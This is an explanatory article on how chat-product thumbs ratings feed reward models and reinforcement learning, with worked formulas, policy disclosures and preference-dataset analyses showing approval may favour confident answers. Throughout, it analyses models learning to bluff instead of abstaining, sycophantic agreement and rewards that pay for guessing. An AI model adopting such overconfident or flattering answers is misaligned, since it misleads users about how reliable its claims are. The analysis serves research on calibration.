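# Thumbs-up ratings from chat products as a training signal, and their effect on calibration

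## How chat ratings become a training reward

Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A production rating is a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart emoji, that an ordinary user leaves on an answer in a live product. Companies use these ratings to see which answers users like, and some also train models on them so that the chatbot gives more answers of that kind.

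Training on thumbs-up ratings may affect calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Users often rate an answer without having checked it. They may prefer a confident answer to a hedged one (with wording such as "probably" or "I think"), or to an abstention, where the model declines to answer because it does not know. If so, training on their ratings could make a model sound surer without making it right more often. For that to happen, users must favor confident answers in their ratings, the software that learns from those ratings must pick up the pattern, and training must carry it into the chatbot's answers. Evidence that one of these steps happens does not show that the next one does.

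### From a tap to a reward

Suppose a user asks when a railway line opened. The chatbot answers "1871", and the user taps thumbs-up. The company's log stores the conversation and a label of 1 for the thumbs-up. It doesn't record why the user gave that rating or include an alternative answer, and nobody has checked the date.

Developers use thumbs-up ratings late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and one or more reward signals score them. An update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

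The railway user is not there to score the new answers, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human approval. Its score serves as the reward. A reward model trained on production ratings is called a user-signal reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe building one for the Meta AI chatbot. They labelled an answer 1 if the user had left a heart on it and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of answers had a heart, so they oversampled those to make up 10% of a training set of one million examples. Each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the answer and the label. They used these examples to train a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model, with a new output layer that gives a single score, to estimate the probability of a heart.

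An answer gets a 0 if the user disliked it, but also if the user liked it and didn't rate it. The reward model therefore learns to distinguish answers that get a thumbs-up from those that don't, which is different from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. A team can avoid this by keeping only answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but then the model learns only from users who rate.

Once the reward model exists, training needs no further user ratings. Han and colleagues had their chat model write four answers to each prompt, then updated it using the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling, with N = 4). A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited the change. A rating on a railway date can affect answers about medicines or tax, because the reward model scores answers partly on features that many of them share, such as tone and length. If a bare "1871" scores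 above "probably the early 1870s", training makes bare dates more common, including for railway lines whose dates the model has no good basis for stating.

The ratings are rarely the only reward. Meta combined a reward model trained on heart reactions with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to several others in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

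### Single ratings and paired comparisons

Annotator preferences are an older and more common kind of training data than chat ratings. A paid or recruited rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and judges which is better. Single ratings and paired comparisons need different loss functions, which measure how far a reward model's predictions are from the labels. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used both in *CharacterFlywheel*, for Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

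For single ratings, the reward model's training loss was binary cross-entropy. The conversation so far is x, the answer is y, the label is s (1 if the user gave a thumbs-up, 0 if not), and the reward model's score is u(x, y). The function σ maps any score to a probability between 0 and 1.

Loss = −[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

If the model predicts a 0.8 chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.22 if the user gives one and 1.61 if not. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all examples.

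For pairs, they used the Bradley-Terry loss, which is based on a 1952 paper on ranking by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Here y₁ is the answer the annotator chose, y₂ is the rejected answer, and r is the score.

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, it gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same result because only the difference counts. Anything that depends only on the conversation, such as its topic or the user's mood, adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Cross-entropy on single ratings doesn't cancel these effects, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning in which situations people tend to give a thumbs-up, regardless of the answer's quality.

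Nie and colleagues found several versions of this problem. Users often didn't rate an early clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward models came to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate responses at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between types of request, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a model could predict the label from the type. The reward models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The team concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

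The same confusion can arise with confidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones. Users give a thumbs-up to 5% of the easy answers and 1% of the hard ones, whether or not the answers are hedged. The chatbot appropriately hedges more on hard questions, in 60% of its answers compared with 10% for easy ones. The 700 hedged answers then receive 11 thumbs-up ratings, a rate of 1.6%, and the 1,300 unhedged answers receive 49, a rate of 3.8%. A reward model trained on these ratings without information about difficulty would learn to score hedged answers lower. Given several answers to the same hard question, it would rank the unhedged ones highest, even though hedging had no effect on users' ratings. A reward model that could infer difficulty perfectly from the question would avoid this error. Real reward models can presumably infer it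 in part, but experiments are needed to show how well.

Paired comparisons avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question. Other problems remain, because the two answers usually differ in several ways at once. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, to keep the preference model from learning those instead of quality. An annotator who likes a confident tone will also reward it in paired comparisons as readily as in thumbs-up ratings.

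### Ratings outside the reward

Ratings can influence a model without entering a loss function, because a company can use them to decide which version to release. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a model, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates along with other measures. Han and colleagues also proposed using the reward model's average score to block any release that would lower the rate of hearts. Launching whichever version gets more thumbs-up ratings puts less pressure on the model than reinforcement learning does, since the choice is among a few finished versions, but any user preference for confident answers would push in the same direction.

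Nie and colleagues used their thumbs model only to choose training examples. The chat model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a fine-tuning example if it scores above a threshold. Ratings also help companies find failures. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person who reads the conversation can often find out what. Using ratings to find failures carries the least risk for calibration, because somebody looks at the answer before anything changes.

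### Users and annotators as raters

Meta's BlenderBot project allows a direct comparison of production ratings with paid raters' judgments. Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 to improve it using conversations with its users. The accompanying paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a plan to train the model in successive large batches, with no live updates. Xu, Ju and colleagues then analysed more than 227,000 of these conversations and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the data (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

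Thirty-one percent of users rated at least one message. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.26% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to about 2.2%, so more than 95% went unrated. Their only guidance was the icons and, after a thumbs-down, a short menu of reasons. The paid crowdworkers had to pass an introductory task and judged every message the team assigned them. Three workers judged each message, and the majority decided the result.

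Xu and colleagues gave the crowdworkers messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, against 82.5% of the messages without any rating, so a thumbs-up raised the chance that a message was good by only about seven points. A thumbs-down was more informative when the user gave a specific reason. The crowdworkers called 38.4% of the "off topic" messages and 53.2% of the "nonsensical" ones good, compared with 70.5% of those disliked for "other" reasons.

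A reward model trained on about 94,000 user thumbs (less the share held back for testing) classified messages correctly 80.7% of the time, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworker model because crowdworkers also labelled the test data. Combining both kinds of data raised accuracy slightly, to 89.2%, so the thumbs had some value. However, the judgments concerned whether a message made sense, stayed on topic and was appropriate, not whether it was true or its confidence was justified.

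Xu and colleagues also tried to clean the users' ratings by removing people whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions of a model trained on the rest. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. This kind of filter catches pranksters and careless raters. It would not catch a preference for confident answers if most users shared it, and neither would a majority vote among three annotators with the same preference. But a company can tell annotators to look up the facts and can check whether they did.

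Later work at Meta used what users wrote in reply to an answer, not just thumbs ratings. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with some feedback and only 1.25% as praise. The team had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback, then trained on the rewrite as preferred to the original. This provides a pair of answers to compare, which a single thumbs rating does not. The feedback can also explain what was wrong with the original answer, as when a user writes that the railway opened in 1874.

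### What companies disclose

The main companies' consumer policies allow training on conversations that users have rated. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates an answer from its chatbot Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may use it for research and training. Anthropic also lists the thumbs buttons as one way in which chats in its commercial products may become training data.

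Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* tells users that trained teams review feedback and the attached conversation, and that Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years and uses the data to develop machine-learning technologies. According to the excerpt of Google's privacy notice that ConductAtlas published, turning off the activity setting keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback, the same exception OpenAI makes. Under the *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its service for developers, Google collects both thumbs ratings and votes between competing outputs, so users can supply paired comparisons as well as single ratings.

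These permissions do not specify what a company does with a rated conversation. It could train a model to imitate the text, use the conversation as a labelled example for a reward model, send it to a reviewer, or not use it at all. Documents about particular models add little detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The user data entry in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but does not mention ratings. Google's summary for the Gemma 4 model lists chats with Gemini Apps.

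Anthropic's notice on its training data is more specific and lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Its description of training data does not list user ratings separately, but the card says that paid crowd workers help through "preference selection". None of these documents shows that thumb ratings were used as a reward in training a current model. The firm public evidence that ratings have been used this way comes from Meta's papers and OpenAI's account of the 2025 update.

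### Measuring calibration

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five. Three answers in each group are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |

The answers at 60% are well calibrated. Those at 90% are overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Expected calibration error, the most common summary figure, groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number of answers. Here, half the answers have a gap of 30 points and half have none, so the error is 15 points, or 0.15. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same error because the measure ignores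 the sign of the gap, so a study of overconfidence has to report the direction as well.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The ten answers average 0.285.

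The two measures can give different results for the same change. If the chatbot had said 60% every time, its expected calibration error would have been zero, but its percentages would not have helped the user tell good answers from bad ones. The Brier score would have improved only to 0.24. A model can approach a Brier score of zero only by giving high confidence to its right answers and low confidence to its wrong ones. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since a perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 90% confidence would still get three or fewer right about 8% of the time.

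Expected calibration error and the Brier score cover only the answers that a model gives. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which neither score measures.

The kind of confidence a study measures also matters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so for a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a natural measure of its internal confidence in that answer. In longer answers, the probability is spread over many ways of saying the same thing, so some researchers instead ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. A model can also write out its confidence as a percentage, but it generates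 that percentage like any other text, and nothing in its design forces the percentage to match the internal probability. Readers also infer confidence from the wording, and "The line opened in 1871" sounds more confident than "I think it was 1871".

A model's internal probability, its stated confidence and its wording can differ within a single answer. A model might give "1871" an internal probability of 0.55, state the date without a hedge, and write "90% sure" when the user asks. Users see the wording and occasionally a percentage, but never the internal probabilities, so their ratings can only reward the visible text. Training on those ratings can still distort the internal probabilities, because reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely whether or not they are true. A study that finds well-calibrated internal probabilities after such training has not shown that the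 chatbot's wording is equally well calibrated.

Much of the evidence on production ratings concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy overlaps with overconfidence when a chatbot confirms a user's false date as fact. But a chatbot can also be overconfident without being sycophantic, as when it gives a wrong date in reply to a neutral question. It can be sycophantic and underconfident if it says it is no longer sure of a correct date because the user objected. Praise for a user's bad poem is sycophantic but has no accuracy to measure, so evidence that thumbs-up ratings reward flattery is relevant to calibration only when the flattery includes a claim that could be wrong.

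## When approval pays for guessing: the theory

Training on ratings makes highly rated answers more common, so its effect on confidence depends on which answers earn approval. A simple model of one user and one question shows when a chatbot that maximizes approval should answer confidently and when it should say "I don't know". The result depends heavily on how often users notice errors.

### Answering or abstaining

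Let p be the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, and d the chance that the user notices if it is wrong. An answer earns a reward of +1 if it is right or if the user misses the error, and −1 if the user notices the error. Abstaining earns h on average, a number between −1 and +1 that depends on how users react to "I don't know".

The answer is wrong and the user notices with probability d(1 − p). Otherwise it looks right. The expected reward for answering is therefore:

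[1 − d(1 − p)] − d(1 − p) = 1 − 2d(1 − p)

Abstaining wins when h is larger than this, which means:

p < 1 − (1 − h)/(2d)

Suppose h is 0.2, so that users mildly approve of an honest "I don't know" but like a good answer much more.

| Share of errors that users notice (d) | Abstaining wins if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% or less | never |

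When users notice 40% of errors (d = 0.4), a chatbot with no chance of being right earns 0.2 by inventing an answer, the same as it would earn by abstaining. If users notice fewer errors, inventing an answer always earns more. Friendlier reactions to abstention lower this threshold, but with h at 0.6, users must still notice more than 20% of errors before abstaining can earn more. If users dislike abstention and h is −0.2, they must notice more than 60%.

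When users catch errors, their ratings penalize confident mistakes. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code finds out at once if it crashes, so d is close to 1. An answer with an even chance of being right then scores 0 on average, less than the 0.2 for abstaining, so training on such ratings should make the chatbot more cautious. But d includes only errors that users notice before they rate. Someone who learns a week later that the railway opened in 1874 may never go back to change a thumbs-up.

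A chatbot serves both kinds of user. Suppose half the questions are about code, where users notice 90% of errors, and half are about history, where they notice 10%. If the reward model can tell the topics apart, the policy that earns the most reward is to abstain on code when the chance of being right is below 56%, but always to answer history questions, even if that means bluffing.

Users also reject some right answers, such as a correct date that contradicts what they believe. If they reject right answers with probability f, the expected reward for answering is 1 − 2fp − 2d(1 − p), which rises with accuracy at a rate of 2(d − f). When f equals d, approval carries no information about accuracy. When f is larger than d, as can happen with popular misconceptions, wrong answers get a higher expected reward than right ones.

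*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human feedback creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". In this model, that happens only when d equals f. If users notice half of all errors and wrongly reject a tenth of right answers, each extra ten points of accuracy still raises the reward by 0.08. DeVilling supports the claim with philosophical argument and example conversations, but doesn't measure how often raters catch mistakes.

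### When a hedge pays

A chatbot can also give an answer and mark it as uncertain. Suppose "probably" lowers the reward by c when the answer looks right, because users like it less, but softens the penalty for a noticed error by s. Hedging then pays when:

d(1 − p) > c/(c + s)

With c = 0.1 and s = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.2. If users notice every error, the chatbot should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. If they notice 40% of errors, it should hedge only below 50%, and if they notice 20% or less, it should never hedge. In the 40% case, the chatbot should write "The line opened in 1871" without hedging whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%, so readers can't use the wording to tell good answers from doubtful ones.

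A hedge may also prompt people to check the answer. If it raises d from 0.4 to 0.6, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.6 without the hedge and 0.4 with it, even if nobody minds the word "probably". Experiments on raters would have to test whether hedges have this effect and measure c and s.

### Rewards that favor honest confidence

Other reward rules favor abstaining when a chatbot is too unsure of its answer. Under the threshold rule, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and abstaining earns 0. If the chatbot's chance of being right is p, its expected reward for answering is p − t, so it should answer only when p exceeds t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give the example of t = 0.85, where a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

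User approval follows the same rule if users notice every error. Subtracting 0.2 from each of the rewards in the example above (1, −1 and 0.2) and halving the results gives 0.4, −0.6 and 0, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.6.

The Brier score works for stated percentages. If the chatbot states a probability q when its real chance of being right is p, its expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

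The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the chatbot states, and the second is zero only when q equals p. With a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report is the best one. Proper rules are mixtures of threshold scores, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Averaging the threshold rule over every t from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on whether the answer was right. The Brier score therefore rewards good judgment at every cutoff, rather than at only one.

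Both rules require knowing whether the answer was right, but a thumbs-up records only that it seemed right. An answer seems right with probability 1 − d(1 − p). If a company applied the Brier score to users' impressions, the chatbot would score best by stating that probability instead of p, so even a proper scoring rule would reward overconfidence when users miss errors. For example, if an answer has an even chance of being right and users notice 40% of errors, the chatbot would score best by claiming 80% confidence.

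### Tests that reward guessing

The best-known argument that rewards encourage guessing concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation of hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. First, learning to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

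The second part explains why post-training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for an expression of uncertainty.

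OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the point with two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but if each error loses a point, o4-mini averages −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence models through developers, who use the scores to choose data, methods and versions.

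Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold rule on a different scale, with a penalty of 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The same team tested the idea on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with a safeguard that had it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard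 improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Benchmarks and users discourage abstention in different ways. A benchmark has an answer key, so it catches every error, but it scores "I don't know" as an error too (d = 1 and h = −1 in the approval model). Giving credit for abstention fixes this for benchmarks. Users may be quite happy with "I don't know" and still reward guessing, because without an answer key they can miss errors. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply unchanged to thumbs ratings, and reforming benchmarks would not reform ratings.

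### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

Wei Xing, in an essay on the news site ScienceAlert, argues that commercial incentives would sustain hallucinations because users want confident answers to any question, and because fast, overconfident answers cost less to compute than careful ones. In the terms used here, Xing expects h to be low. Ratings and experiments can test this claim about users.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, must always continue the text and cannot detect when it lacks the facts. In their view, rewards change only the style of its output, and it can abstain reliably only if an outside system checks its claims. They support this with experiments in which such a system blocked all false answers.

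A checker's success doesn't rule out training as another solution. A transformer can write "I don't know" as easily as it writes a date, so the dispute is over whether it has any usable signal for when to do so. Moon cites a 2026 study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues that found such a signal. Models' confidence predicted when they abstained, and in one model it caused them to abstain. Even if rewards changed only style, that would still matter for calibration, because users judge confidence by the wording.

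*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes errors both to missing knowledge and to rewards for guessing, but does not measure the two separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out this gap and tries to close it with an experiment that compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

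Moon's own experiments show that stating a rule is not enough to make a model follow it. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained more when explicitly given the option, but not when the penalty for errors rose. This is a reason not to rely on prompt instructions, but it is less relevant to rewards during training, which change the model whether or not it can reason about a threshold.

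Good incentives also have a drawback. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated model may have to abstain very often to become reliable. If a chatbot must be at least 90% confident to answer, one that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time would have to decline every question. Users would probably give it few thumbs-up ratings, both because they dislike hedging and because it would never answer their questions.

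### Unrated answers

The −1 for a noticed error applies only if the user presses thumbs-down. Most answers get no rating, and some reward models, such as Meta's model for heart reactions, count a missing rating as a 0. Suppose one user reads "probably the early 1870s, but I'm not certain", finds it useful and moves on. Another reads a confident "1869", sees that it is wrong and closes the window. The honest answer and the false one both get a 0.

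This weakens the incentive to abstain even when users are good at catching errors. Keep h at 0.2 (say a fifth of users press thumbs-up for "I don't know" and the rest press nothing), but let a noticed error earn 0 instead of −1. Answering now earns 1 − d(1 − p), and abstaining wins only if:

p < 1 − (1 − h)/d

If users notice every error, the cutoff falls from 60% to 20%. Abstaining can pay only if they notice more than 80% of errors, up from 40%. If only one user in a hundred rates anything, all the rewards shrink by the same factor, so the cutoff doesn't change.

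### How training magnifies a small preference

A slight preference for confident answers can produce a large change in the chatbot, even with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual penalty is a constant b times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed. It is zero if nothing has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the constant as a price on moving away from the starting model. Training then aims to maximize:

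average reward − b × KL divergence

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. Setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero shows that:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/b)

If a confident style of answer earns r more than a hedged one, dividing one probability by the other shows that training multiplies the odds of the confident style by exp(r/b). With r = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that was confident in half its answers becomes confident in 88%, and one that started at 20% ends at 65%. Halving the penalty to b = 0.025 would take the first chatbot from 50% to 98%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards with only two values, finding that any advantage in reward eventually dominates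 when b is small enough.

Real answers within each style earn different rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but its theorem applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Training makes the trait more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/b) is higher among answers that have it than among those that don't. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few very popular answers can make a trait more common even if answers with that trait earn less on average. Suppose hedged answers all earn 0.5, while 90% of confident ones earn 0.4 and 10% earn 0.9. Confident answers average only 0.45, but with b = 0.05, training shifts an even split between the two styles to more than 99% confident answers.

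The result also implies that training has nothing to amplify if the starting model always hedges on a question or never does. The shift is largest where the model already hedges sometimes but not always.

Repeated updates can compound the effect. A company might train each new version on fresh ratings and measure the penalty from the previous version instead of the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds with the same reward have the same ideal solution as one round with a penalty of b/k. Two rounds with the numbers above would turn the even split into 98 to 2. The equivalence holds only for the ideal solution, and in the paper's experiments, resetting the starting point scored higher on the true reward than lowering b.

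Best-of-N sampling magnifies preferences differently, since it uses only the ranking of the answers. If half of a chatbot's answers are confident and the reward model always scores those above hedged ones, the best of four is confident 94% of the time. The size of the gap in score doesn't matter, as long as the confident answers always score higher.

Other rewards can weaken this effect. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total and the rest doesn't depend on confidence, the gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02, and the even split moves only to 60 to 40. A reward for accuracy could reverse the shift.

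### What the theory predicts

The calculations assume values for d, h and r that only evidence can supply. They lead to several predictions:

- People who can't check an answer should rate confident errors about as highly as confident right answers. People who know the subject or look it up should rate the errors much lower.
- "I don't know" should do worst against a guess where mistakes are hard to spot, and better in areas such as programming, where they show quickly.
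- A reward model that treats silence as 0 should score abstentions lower, relative to confident errors, than one trained only on explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
- Training on approval should increase confident wording more than accuracy when users rarely notice errors. The change should grow with a weaker KL penalty, more rounds of training or a larger N.
- Training on ratings from people who reliably catch errors should reduce overconfidence. If it increases overconfidence anyway, unnoticed errors can't be the main cause, and a dislike of hedging or abstention becomes the likelier explanation.

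## What large preference datasets reward

The theory doesn't specify how much people like confident answers or dislike hedges and "I don't know". Companies keep most of their thumbs ratings private, but researchers have released large datasets of human choices between chatbot answers, and several teams have analyzed these to find which traits people prefer. Most of their results address only whether people favor confident answers, which is the first step toward a miscalibrated chatbot.

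### Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. It had gathered around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Like people who press a thumbs button, the voters judge answers to their own questions, but they choose between two answers instead of rating one.

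Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked for traits shared by the answers people voted for in 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model each pair of answers and a list of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements" and "refuses to answer the question". For each trait, Gemini picked the answer that showed it more, or marked both or neither. The team then compared these picks with the human votes.

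Their "strength" score multiplies two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares how often the picked answer also won the vote with the 50% that chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

strength = kappa × relevance

For example, Gemini labeled one answer as more confident in 43% of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the more confident answer won about 62% of these, which gives a kappa of 0.23 and a strength of 0.10. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 if the trait rarely separates the two answers or doesn't predict the vote.

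A common trait with a small effect can therefore have the same strength as a rare trait with a large one. On Chatbot Arena, admitting limits or uncertainty and refusing to answer both have a strength of −0.05. Gemini labeled 27% of pairs as differing in admitted uncertainty, and the answer that admitted more won 41% of the votes in those pairs. It labeled only 7% of pairs as differing in refusal, and the answer that refused won one vote in eight.

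Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other datasets. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, many on controversial or value-laden topics. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. For each of five traits, the table gives the strength and, in brackets, the share of votes won by the answer with more of that trait, calculated from the published kappa values. The MultiPref column uses only the human judgments.

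| The answer that ... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.13 (76%) | 0.07 (76%) |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 (62%) | 0.10 (61%) | 0.06 (65%) |
| is more verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.26 (64%) | 0.34 (68%) |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | −0.01 (48%) | 0.01 (53%) |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 (13%) | −0.05 (34%) | 0.01 (59%) |

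People in all three datasets favored the more confident answer, by similar margins. Only the Chatbot Arena voters clearly marked down admissions of uncertainty.

The theory predicts that unearned confidence will impress people less if they know the subject. MultiPref is only a weak test of this. Experts favored the same traits as non-experts, but less strongly. For instance, the strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Confidence was not among the five traits on which the groups differed most.

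### How far to trust the labels

All these figures depend on Gemini's labels. To check them, two members of the team labeled 101 pairs by hand for ten traits. Gemini's labels always matched theirs on which answer refused, though a sample this small can contain only a few refusals. The labels matched 84% of the time on which answer was more confident and 64% on which was more factually correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The two people agreed with each other on the more confident answer 67% of the time. The ten traits did not include admitting uncertainty.

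The results also depend on the labeling model. When Findeis and colleagues compared answers from GPT-5.1 Chat and the older GPT-4o, Gemini labeled the newer model's answers as slightly less confident (−0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled them as much more confident (0.44). On a sample of 1,000 MultiPref pairs with expert judgments, confidence had a strength of 0.21 with GPT-4o mini as the labeler, more than three times the figure in the table.

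The evidence that raters prefer confident answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they prefer them. The score for factual correctness needs even more care, because it records which answer Gemini labeled as more correct, and nobody checked the facts. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini tended to label the same answers correct, confident, long and well structured. They note that such links may often be real, but that the labeling model's biases may exaggerate them.

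### Ratings on a 100-point scale

The PRISM data also contain numerical ratings, collected in late 2023 from crowdworkers in 35 countries. Each participant held up to seven conversations. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

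The researchers measured twelve features of each answer with simple text rules and used a regression to estimate how each feature related to the rating. The regression compares answers within the same conversation, so it removes differences between topics and between strict and generous raters. It also adjusts for the other features, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen.

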